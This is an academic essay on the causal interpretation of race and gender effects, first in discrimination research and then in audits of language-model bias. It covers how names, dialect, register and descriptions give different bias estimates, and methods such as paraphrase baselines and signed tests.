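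*Causation and Race* (Holland, 2003) instead uses race to show how the effects of other causes vary between groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, for example, a stronger résumé helped applicants with White names more than those with Black names, so the résumé's quality is the cause and race alters the size of its effect. This describes a racial difference in the treatment of applicants without explaining what produces it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) also accepts that nobody can assign race at random, and says researchers should explain how their experimental results bear on causal claims about discrimination. The main proposals for connecting the results to these claims each replace race or gender with something an experimenter can change.

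### Perceptions, bundles and signals

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) treats the decision-maker's perception of the trait, rather than the trait itself, as the cause. A researcher can change whether a recruiter believes an applicant is a woman, even though nobody can change the applicant's gender. Greiner adds in *Timing Is Everything* that the natural starting point for the treatment is then the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait.

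That moment determines which other variables a researcher may hold fixed. Rachel's years of experience come before it, so the researcher can reasonably compare her with a man who has the same number. The recruiter's impression of her confidence at an interview comes later and may result from her perceived gender. Comparing only applicants who made equally good impressions could therefore hide part of the effect, a mistake that statisticians call post-treatment bias.

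Marcellesi finds it ad hoc to treat perceptions as the cause, because one could just as well say that perceived experience, not experience, affects pay. That claim about experience seems true and harmless, since a recruiter who believes a forged diploma will respond as if it were genuine. Marcellesi also asks whose perception matters when a wage gap results from many employers' decisions. This is a problem for studies of wages across an economy, but much less of one for an experiment that records each employer's decision.

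A harder problem arises when perceived race differs from actual race. An employer who discriminates against a racial group but judges race by skin colour alone will penalise some people outside the group and spare some inside it. Marcellesi doubts that this would count as racial discrimination. The answer probably depends on the purpose of the study. The employer's belief about a person's race is what matters for judging the employer's conduct, but it is not enough for measuring the harm to a racial group.

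Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which can change separately. They recommend exposing decision-makers to a racial cue, as in a correspondence experiment, or studying how one element varies among people of the same race, for instance by comparing Black applicants from different neighbourhoods.

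Suk and Lyu apply a similar idea to exam questions. In 1987, about 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a question about basketball on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Asking what a girl would have answered with a typical boy's exposure to sport is much clearer than asking what she would have answered if she had been a boy. A school could also change that exposure.

To define such effects, Suk and Lyu split an attribute into a component A_Y, which affects the outcome directly, and a component A_D, which affects it through a mediator, a variable that lies between the two. Their simplest illustration is a cigarette, which normally delivers nicotine and other substances together, although one can imagine a cigarette with only one of them. The effect of A_Y with A_D held at the value d is

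E[Y(A_Y = 1, A_D = d)] - E[Y(A_Y = 0, A_D = d)]

This requires only that each component could meaningfully change without the other. It does not require anybody to change the attribute as a whole.

The effects of the individual elements that make up race or gender need not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a screener deducts two points from a file only if it has both a woman's name and an employment gap. A researcher who started with a man's name and no gap, then tested each change separately, would find no effect, but making both changes would lower the score by two points.

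Suk and Lyu also describe Weinberger's proposal to manipulate signals, which are variables that reliably track an attribute nobody can manipulate. For example, a person's gender normally influences their name, so recruiters can infer gender from the name. The experimenter breaks this link for the files in the study, but recruiters still read the names as they normally would. If changing the name then changes their decisions, this is evidence of gender discrimination, provided that they respond to the name because it tracks gender. They might instead dislike "Rachel" for some other reason. One way to check would be to state each applicant's gender outright and see whether the name still affects decisions.

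### The constructivist critique

These proposals don't settle what race and gender are. Constructivists hold that they consist of social relations and meanings and are not simply bodily traits. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, cite Kohler-Hausmann's (2018) argument that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop this argument by challenging modularity, the assumption that each equation in a causal model represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others.

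Their main example comes from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. With A for sex, D for department and Y for the decision, the usual causal model has two equations:

D = f(A)

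Y = g(A, D)

To find a direct effect of sex (A), the analyst sets everyone's department (D) to the same value, such as mathematics, and compares Y for the two values of A. This works only if setting D changes neither the function g nor the meaning of A.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that A keeps its meaning. They argue that in our society, part of what it is to be a woman is to be less associated with mathematics and less encouraged to study it. They call this relation constitutive rather than causal. A water molecule's hydrogen atoms, for example, are part of what it is, and removing one leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties. In their social example, Catholicism would become a different religion if every Catholic attended a Saturday service at a Jewish temple instead of Sunday Mass. If being Catholic merely caused people to attend Mass, the change would leave the rest of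 Catholicism as it was.

They also argue that this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and perhaps unkind. But earlobes have no social significance, so this would not be the kind of wrong people object to in sex discrimination. It would become one if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities. The Berkeley model treats such patterns as indirect effects of sex, separate from the direct effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these patterns make the direct effect discriminatory, so that an analyst who removes them also removes the reason to care about the direct effect.

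Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by considering different theories of race. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a position in a social hierarchy, one cannot change it independently of that hierarchy. If race is a biological trait, one might be able to change it on its own, but they regard this theory as scientifically outdated. Kusner and colleagues had argued that an experimenter can at least intervene on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that one must say what race is before one can say what a perception of it is.

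### Changing one file or a whole society

The critique is strongest against comparisons that alter a whole society. If men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, people might no longer think of mathematics as male, and it is hard to see what admissions in that world would reveal about Berkeley in the 1970s. A correspondence experiment changes the names on some files without changing society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that a researcher can easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but does not attend Mass, and observe the decision. They object to describing the result as the effect of being Catholic with the influence of Mass removed, and they think most interpretations of such experiments make this kind of mistake. A researcher who agrees with them can still report, without any theory of race, that employers called back fewer applicants with Black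 names, but needs such a theory to call the result racial discrimination.

*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* extends the critique to Greiner and Rubin's proposal. It mainly argues that perceiving a person's race and perceiving other features relevant to a decision are often "co-constituted". A recruiter might, for example, find the same cover letter confident when Daniel signs it and pushy when Rachel does. The recruiter never perceives the letter apart from its writer's gender, so it makes no sense to divide the recruiter's response into a part due to gender and a part due to the letter. This is a good objection to dividing up the effect, but a researcher can still randomise the name and measure its total effect, which includes any change in how the recruiter reads the letter.

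Another reply is that causal claims always take some conditions for granted, as when people say that a match caused a fire without mentioning the oxygen. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) compares two diagrams of race and wages. One connects them with a single arrow and leaves the structure of the labour market in the background, while the other represents workers' position in that market separately. The essay argues that the empirical and causal facts do not determine which diagram is right. If so, analysts can legitimately draw race as a simple cause, but they have to defend that choice on other grounds.

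A more exact reply uses causal abstraction, a theory of how causal models at different levels of detail fit together. The temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, but heating a gas in a sealed container still raises its pressure. It would be a mistake to put both temperature and molecular motion in one model as separate variables and try to change one while holding the other fixed. Similarly, one model could contain race as a single variable, and a more detailed model could contain ancestry, appearance, neighbourhood and other people's expectations. Each model needs to be modular only at its own level of detail.

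The two models are consistent only if every detailed change that counts as a change of race has the effect that the simpler model assigns to race. Total cholesterol does not meet this kind of condition, because it is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and other kinds that do not. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up, so total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Race could have a coherent effect on a recruiter's decisions even if constructivists are right about what race is, but whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for other decisions.

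### When the decision-maker receives only text

Much of this dispute does not apply when the decision-maker is a language model. Replacing "Daniel" with "Rachel" is a treatment even by Holland's strict standard, because any file could have either name and the researcher chooses which. The replacement changes only a piece of text, so it raises no puzzle about personal identity.

The effect of the applicant's gender is another matter. Let T be the complete text that the model receives. The applicant's gender A can influence the answer Y only through that text, so

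P(Y | T, A) = P(Y | T)

If the text is fixed, the applicant's gender makes no difference to the model's answer, even if the model rejects every file with a woman's name. To find an effect, the researcher has to change the text and decide which changes count as changing the gender. Changing everything that would differ if Rachel were a man requires knowing what résumé she would have written after a man's career. Changing only the name is clearly defined, but it measures the effect of the name rather than the effect of gender.

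An intervention can be clearly defined without being morally important. Suppose a researcher changed the last digit of each application number from 3 to 7 and the ratings fell by a point. The company would fix the fault, but nobody would call it sex discrimination. Changing the digit is as good an experiment as changing the name, but the name matters more because people use names to tell men from women, and society treats men and women differently in many other ways. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about social meaning therefore still holds, although their objection to modularity does not rule out changing the name in an application file.

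The name is also rarely the only sign of gender in a file. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer applicants' gender after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Putting a man's name on a real woman's application may therefore create conflicting signs, and the swap measures the name's effect in that mixed file. The researcher could also change other signs, such as a women's college or a netball club, but with each change the file describes the original applicant less closely.

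The worry about the cover letter also applies to language models. A model processes each word in the context of other words, so its internal representation of "led a team of twelve" may differ depending on whether "Rachel" or "Daniel" appears above it. Keeping the rest of the text fixed therefore does not guarantee that the model processes it the same way. As with the recruiter, the name's total effect includes any such difference.

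Binkyte and colleagues propose an additional test that instead varies whether an organisation uses the algorithm. An employer can switch a screening program on or off. However, the researchers' measure compares the attribute's total effect on the algorithm's decisions with its total effect on earlier human decisions, so it still treats the attribute as a cause. This matters less if nothing confounds the attribute, because each total effect then equals the observed gap between the groups. The measure is then the change in that gap, which anyone can calculate without deciding whether gender is a cause.

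Because text is easy to edit, researchers can also directly test part of the condition from causal abstraction. Suppose that, for one model and one kind of job, replacing a man's name with a woman's lowers the probability of a "yes" by 0.02, and that changing the pronouns or stating the applicant's gender has the same effect. "The effect of gender" on that model's decisions would then be a reasonable shorthand. If instead changing the name lowers the probability by 0.02, changing the pronouns has no effect, and stating the gender raises it by 0.05, no single number describes the effect of gender, and the researcher should report a separate effect for each cue.

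## Names, pronouns, dialect and other cues for the attribute

Researchers who test a model for bias usually choose one cue and report the result as the effect of race or gender. The cue is an operationalisation, something a researcher can change that stands in for an abstract concept. The choice of cue matters because two cues for the same group can have opposite effects, as Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

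Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models respond to African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and standard American English. They adapted the "matched guise" technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets and other short texts in each dialect and measured which adjectives the models associated with the speaker. In some pairs the texts had the same meaning ("I be so happy" and "I am so happy"), and the prompts never mentioned race. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, the associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that a series of American studies had recorded since 1933. But when the researchers asked about African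 Americans explicitly, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive.

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often chose the death penalty for a murderer whose statement was in the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with Appalachian English and with noisy text to check whether the models penalized any nonstandard writing. They concluded that a general penalty for dialects or errors could not adequately explain their results.

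### What else each cue carries

Every realistic cue is a compound treatment, meaning that it changes several things at once, so researchers need further evidence to attribute its effect to any one of them. A first name can suggest class, age, religion, education and citizenship as well as gender and race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses names from three published lists, keeping the 50 most distinctive for each combination of race and gender. One list's names for White men include Avrohom, Boruch and Yitzchok, which are Jewish, and its names for Black men include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are common among West African Muslims. Another list's names for Black women include Hattie, Mable and Minnie, which were most popular generations ago. Distinctive names also tend to be rare, and rare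 names usually take more tokens, which can itself change a model's output. Tests that change a name resemble real uses in which a program screens job applications or a chatbot has stored its user's name.

Honorifics and pronouns signal gender even when the first name is ambiguous, but "Mrs." also signals that a woman is married. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reports a test in which five models estimated salaries from résumés. Using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the gap in estimated salary between men and women by about $500 in GPT-3.5 and had no significant effect in the other four. Pronouns are unremarkable in a medical note ("she reports chest pain"), but when listed after a name, as in an email signature, they may also hint at the writer's age or politics, since many people leave them out.

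An explicit statement such as "the user is a Black woman" adds little besides the attribute. Patient records and application forms contain such statements, but few people include one when they ask a question about a headache. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may treat the statement as a request for a personalised answer. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers in which models imitate members of a group, and finds cues ranging from "Asian woman" to "Ms. Huang". In its tests of five open models, cues based on names and titles led to less stereotyped self-descriptions than explicit labels did.

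Real résumés often list affiliations, such as membership in a society for Black engineers, and some applicants remove such entries to avoid discrimination. But a membership can also be evidence of initiative or useful contacts. Keita and colleagues gave each racial group its own affiliations. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions also listed a language, while the White versions mentioned a university alumni network and volunteer mentoring. An employer could reasonably value some of these for their own sake, so the differences the study found between racial groups may not be due to race.

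Dialect changes the grammar and vocabulary of the request, which also changes how formal it sounds and what region or class it suggests. Some Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some of its speakers belong to other groups. The dialect is a realistic cue in chat messages and social media posts, but less so in résumés, where even its speakers may write standard English.

After a user's first question, a chatbot has the earlier conversation as context, and Weeber and colleagues consider this the most realistic cue they tested. Earlier conversation also introduces whatever topics the user was discussing. In the prompts of Tonneau and colleagues, adding a conversation raised the average length from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the conversation's source, and made the tone much more positive.

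Writing style can also be a cue, even when everyone uses standard English. For example, women on average use more hedges ("maybe", "I think") than men, though many men hedge too. Style is present in everything a user types, but changing it also changes how direct, polite and long a request is.

### One group, four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether such cues are interchangeable. They expanded 501 requests for advice into 4,440 about symptoms, 5,000 about starting salaries and 5,000 about legal problems, choosing cases in which the right answer should not depend on the user's race or gender. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a salary. The researchers then signalled the user's race or gender by adding a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation, or by translating the request into African American English, which produced 14.8 million prompts. GPT-5 nano,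 a small OpenAI model, did the translations, and a native speaker of the dialect reviewed all 546 phrases used in them and corrected two. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each request, the researchers subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. This gives a list of changes for each cue, one per request. The correlation between two lists is close to 1 if both cues change the same answers in the same way, and close to 0 if their effects are unrelated.

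| Cues for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue affected how a model's answers changed more than the race it signaled did. The changes had an average correlation of 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race, and 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of cue. So telling a model that the user's name is Tyrone changed its answers in almost the same way as telling it that the name is Todd.

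Sampling noise affects these correlations. Every change is measured against the same answers without a cue, so any randomness in those answers raises every correlation. The figure for dialect is probably too low, because each request had only one dialect translation but a hundred Black names from each list, and an average over fewer answers is noisier. But each request also had a hundred conversations with Black users from each dataset, and the changes these produced still correlated with those from other kinds of cue at only about 0.7, so noise alone cannot explain why the correlations are low.

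The choice of cue also affected the measured bias. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of nine combinations. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a test with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the direction that most cues showed.

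Many of these reversals involve small effects. For salary advice from GPT-5.2, all the ratios for race lay between 0.999 and 1.018, but this still counted as a reversal because the sample of prompts was large enough to make even tiny differences statistically clear. The majority of cues is also a questionable standard for judging a single cue, because three of the eight or so votes came from name lists with nearly identical effects. This overlap helps explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority.

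Weeber and colleagues independently ran a similar comparison with six cues, seven models and 10.5 million responses. Answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, probably because they compared the answers themselves rather than the changes from a baseline. Whether somebody should see a doctor, for example, depends far more on the symptom than on the user, so any two cues will produce similar answers to most questions. The conclusions about groups still varied widely with the cue. An explicit statement of the attribute in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and attribute, while a name in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) did so in only one.

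Real conversations produced significant differences in nine combinations, and another cue gave exactly the same pattern in only two of them. Each group had just five conversations, and the researchers had not matched their topics, so some of these differences may come from the choice of conversations.

### Asking the model which group it infers

Some cues might have little effect because the model does not connect them with the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked their names with people in Chicago, while Tonneau and colleagues asked the models themselves to classify the writer of each prompt as Black, White or unknown. The table gives the percentage of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black".

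| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4 | 65.1 | 99.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| Names (three lists) | 4.7 to 11.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 to 35.6 |
| Conversations (two datasets) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Llama and OLMo answered "White" for nearly every prompt without a cue, so their high scores on White names reflect a default and are weak evidence about the names. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when there was no cue.

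Keita and colleagues got much higher figures from four models, because their résumés combined names with affiliations and other cues. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because the models answered that they could not tell. Comparing the study's Black and White versions is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unstated race.

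In this check, Tonneau and colleagues told the models that most of the prompts contained demographic cues and that they should guess even from weak signals. A model's guesses under those instructions may not match what influences its medical advice when nobody asks about race. OLMo never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet it recommended starting salaries about 8% lower when the request was in that dialect.

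Tonneau and colleagues used the models' guesses to test two explanations for the disagreement between cues. Cues may differ in how strongly a model associates them with the group, and they may also differ in the linguistic features they bring with them. The researchers summarised these features by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade needed to read a text. Prompts without a cue averaged grade 6.1. Dialect lowered this by 0.7, names raised it by a little over 1, and conversations raised it by about 5.

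They then predicted each answer from the race the model inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the reading grade, comparing only versions of the same request. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, an inference that the user was Black was associated with a salary $1,239 higher, a Black cue with one $238 higher, and each additional reading grade with one $254 lower. Reading grade was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race was significant in seven.

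This supports both explanations, but the evidence for linguistic features is stronger. With controls for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, inferred race remained significant in only four combinations, none involving GPT-5.2. The study also didn't randomise the inferences, so whatever leads a model to infer that a user is Black might also change its advice directly.

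### Dialect in newer models

The contrast that Hofmann and colleagues found has persisted in later models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the models read short biographies with distinctively Black or White first names and answered yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 judged people with Black names hireable more often, by 3.1 percentage points on average. In another, the models read self-introductions in African American English or standard English, and all 19 judged the people who used African American English hireable less often, by 30.5 points on average.

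The models also called the tone of the dialect texts professional 77 points less often. This may only reflect a convention about workplace English, although Törnberg argues that nothing in the dialect's grammar justifies the penalty. That explanation is less convincing for the hiring result and for the finding that 16 models rated the writers less intelligent. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions, which were different texts from the biographies, so the gap between 3.1 and -30.5 does not reflect the difference in cues alone. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid penalising Black names, which are easy to audit, but have paid less attention to dialect. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not compare models before and after such training.

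Dialect can also have a larger effect when a model sees the same message in two dialects together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a standard English version written by a paid annotator. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The ratings favoured standard English, and the gap was generally larger when the model rated both versions in one request. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, grew by 52%.

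Vohra and Ravikiran found that side-by-side comparison produced only ties when names were the cue. Tweets in two dialects may look less like a fairness test and more like two pieces of writing to compare.

In the side-by-side prompts, naming the dialect increased the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Hofmann and colleagues got positive associations when they made race explicit, but they named a racial group and asked about its members, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a tweet. A model could describe Black people favourably and still give a low rating to a text labelled as African American English, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

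### Whether an effect of register is an effect of gender

A register is a style of language associated with a particular setting or group. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real writing requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two registers. The women-associated version added hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and words such as "we" and "our". The men-associated version avoided these, so "Let's compose an email together" became "Compose an email".

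Four models then answered both versions. For emails and job applications, most of them wrote simpler text in response to the women-associated register. GPT-4's replies to that register also scored lower on a formality index that rises with the share of nouns and falls with the share of verbs. They scored 60.2 versus 63.1 for emails, and 66.0 versus 67.7 for job applications. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies as shorter, but word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails.

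They repeated the comparison, this time telling the model in each request to sign off with one of the most common men's or women's names. The gender of the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies, but register again affected readability and word length in emails and job applications. These effects were modest, at roughly 0.4 of a school grade for job applications, and the difference in email length was no longer significant. The null result for names applies only to their use as sign-offs. The name at the bottom of an email has little bearing on how long its sentences should be, but the same name on a résumé could still change a model's salary estimate.

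The model might just be copying the user's style. Van Koevering and Field argue against this because the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the replies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because replies vary for many reasons. Register may explain only a small part of that variation, so copying could account for register's whole effect and still explain little of the total. Van Koevering and Field also checked whether hedges and similar features carried over into the replies, which is more useful evidence. These features explained only part of the effect, and only for a few measures. In the example they print, the reply to the women-associated request begins with a friendly offer to help before the email starts. If such openings are common, they could lower the formality score even when the email itself is no less formal.

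There are two further reasons for caution about calling this an effect of gender. First, the rewritten requests exaggerate the features. Women-associated requests for emails contained 9 hedges on average, and human raters found the women-associated rewrites less realistic than the men-associated ones (3.35 against 4.33 out of 5). Second, there is little evidence that the models respond to the register because they associate it with women. A simple classifier could predict the register from the internal state of a small Llama model with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the sign-off name with 71.7%, but Van Koevering and Field found that the model represented the two largely independently, so a man who hedges would presumably get the same plain prose.

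Women as a group could still get different replies if they use the register more often. Suppose the register lowers the reading level of a job application by 0.4 of a grade, and 30% of women's requests and 20% of men's use it. The average gap between women and men is then (0.30 - 0.20) × 0.4, or 0.04 of a grade. Estimating the real gap requires knowing how men and women write to chatbots, which researchers can't learn by rewriting requests. It also helps to know how much the replies change after a rewording unrelated to gender, a comparison called a paraphrase baseline.

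### Separating the name from the description

Keita and colleagues first varied several cues together and then separately. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, a man's and a woman's for each of six racial or ethnic groups, and left the applicant's qualifications and past jobs unchanged. The gender cues were a name, an honorific, pronouns and some descriptive phrases. For example, one applicant appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert with training in fairness.

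The men's versions got higher average salary estimates from every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The difference could be due to gender, the descriptions, or both. To find out, Keita and colleagues also made crossed versions of 300 of the résumés, with a man's name, honorific and pronouns above the descriptions from the women's versions, and the reverse. They dropped GPT-3.5, which was no longer available. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary, as a percentage of the average for the original women's versions. Asterisks mark effects that are not statistically significant.

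| Model | Role | Man's name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Recruiter | -0.41* | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek | Recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Llama | Recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 |
| Mistral | Recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | -0.19* | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 |
| Llama | Senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | Senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 |

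The two effects add up to the gap between the original versions. For DeepSeek as a recruiter, the gap is 1.47 + 1.03 = 2.50%, and the name, honorific and pronouns account for 59% of it. In the four cases where their effect is significant, they account for 32% to 59% of the gap, although these shares are imprecise with only 300 résumés. For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap. In the main study, men's versions got about 1% more from this model in both roles, and that result alone could easily be misread as the model paying men more for being men.

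The descriptions were meant to reflect gender stereotypes, and human writers tend to describe women as warm and men as decisive. If recommendation letters or résumés follow this pattern, the descriptions could cost women money even when a model ignores their names. But "technical lead" and "people manager" are also different kinds of work, so a model that had never seen a gendered name might still estimate different salaries for them.

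## Separating the attribute from the wording

Keita and colleagues could test the effect of a name separately from that of a job description because the two appear in different parts of a résumé. A word is harder to separate from its meaning. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical note changes the patient's gender, but it also edits the text, and language models sometimes change their answers after edits that should make no difference. Some of the changes in a model's answers after a gender swap may therefore be caused by the edit rather than by the patient's gender.

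### One attribute, many possible edits

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, uses the term treatment variation irrelevance for the assumption that every way of making a change has the same effect. For a language model, let Y(a, k) be the probability of a "yes" when the person's gender is a and the prompt expresses it in way k. The assumption is

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every gender a and any two ways of expressing it, k and k′

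If this holds, k can be dropped, and the effect of gender is one number, Y(woman) - Y(man).

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that edits to prompts violate the assumption. Replacing "male" with "female" is a precise, repeatable change of text but an ill-defined change of gender. Even this one-word swap is a compound treatment, because the two words also differ in how common they are and in which words usually accompany them, and the model may respond to any of these differences. The researcher could have changed the pronouns or the name instead, and different cues for the same group can have opposite effects.

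Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal inference literature. Researchers can refine the intervention until its remaining versions all have the same effect, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or settle for an average effect over versions. Yang and colleagues choose a form of the third, testing whether a gender swap changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size. The change in output after the harmless edit is the paraphrase baseline.

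### Matching the size of the edit

To build the baseline, they first measure the share of the prompt's tokens that the gender swap changes. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one patient's 58-token question, the swap changed one token, and so did the paraphrase, which replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache. If 50 attempts all miss the target share, they normally keep the closest one that does not exceed it. The shares need to match because larger edits change more answers. When they increased the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's flip rate (the share of cases in which its answer changed) rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question.

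The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9% might have suggested that gender strongly influenced the model. A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The baseline therefore makes the larger model's apparent gender effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

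They also re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that changes of gender and style affect models more than they affect human clinicians. The four kinds of edit were swapping the gender words, removing them, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") and adding colourful language (exclamations, "really"). Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each description: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests.

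Yang and colleagues compared the answers in five ways. The flip rate, the phi coefficient and mutual information use only the final answers. The latter two measure how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) and Jensen-Shannon (JSD) divergences use the probabilities behind the answers. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average,

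JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log[P(k)/M(k)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. If the probability of a yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still yes and the flip rate records nothing, but the JSD is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each description, they subtracted the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the targeted edit, and tested whether the average difference was above zero.

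Combining four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gives 120 tests. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five were for colourful language in the smaller model, and none involved gender.

A hundred descriptions is a small sample, and some of the questions left little room for change. The smaller model classified 99% of the original patients as needing resources, so its answers to that question could hardly flip. As a check, Yang and colleagues asked the models "Is this patient male?", and the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. The method can therefore detect a very large effect, but a bias in medical advice would presumably be much smaller. In simulations, JSD and KL detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed, so the lack of a gender effect on those two measures is better evidence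 than the flip rate.

### The same flip rate with different directions

These five measures show how much the answers change but not whether the changes favour men or women, so they can hide a bias completely. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether to interview each applicant in a set of 100 applications with men's names. The researcher then makes two altered copies of every application, one with a woman's name and one with a paraphrased sentence.

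| Edit | Yes becomes no | No becomes yes | Flip rate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's name to woman's name | 15 | 0 | 15% | -0.15 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 7 | 15% | -0.01 |

With the woman's name, 15 applicants lost an interview and none gained one, while with the paraphrase, eight lost an interview and seven gained one. The flip rates are equal, so comparing them doesn't reveal this difference.

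McNemar's test detects the difference by using only the pairs that flipped. If an edit has no directional effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The probability of 15 flips all going the same way is then 2 × (1/2)^15, or about 0.00006. A split of 8 to 7 is as even as 15 flips can be, so p = 1. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two splits, gives p = 0.006 if the flips are independent.

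A signed regression gives the size of the effect as well:

Δ_i = β d_i + ε_i

Here Δ_i is the change in the answer for application i, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and d_i is +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and -1 if it does the reverse. Every d_i in the example is +1, so β is the average change, -0.15, with a standard error of 0.036. For the paraphrase, the average change is -0.01, with a standard error of 0.039. The same regression can use log-odds instead of answers, which lets it also detect shifts too small to change an answer.

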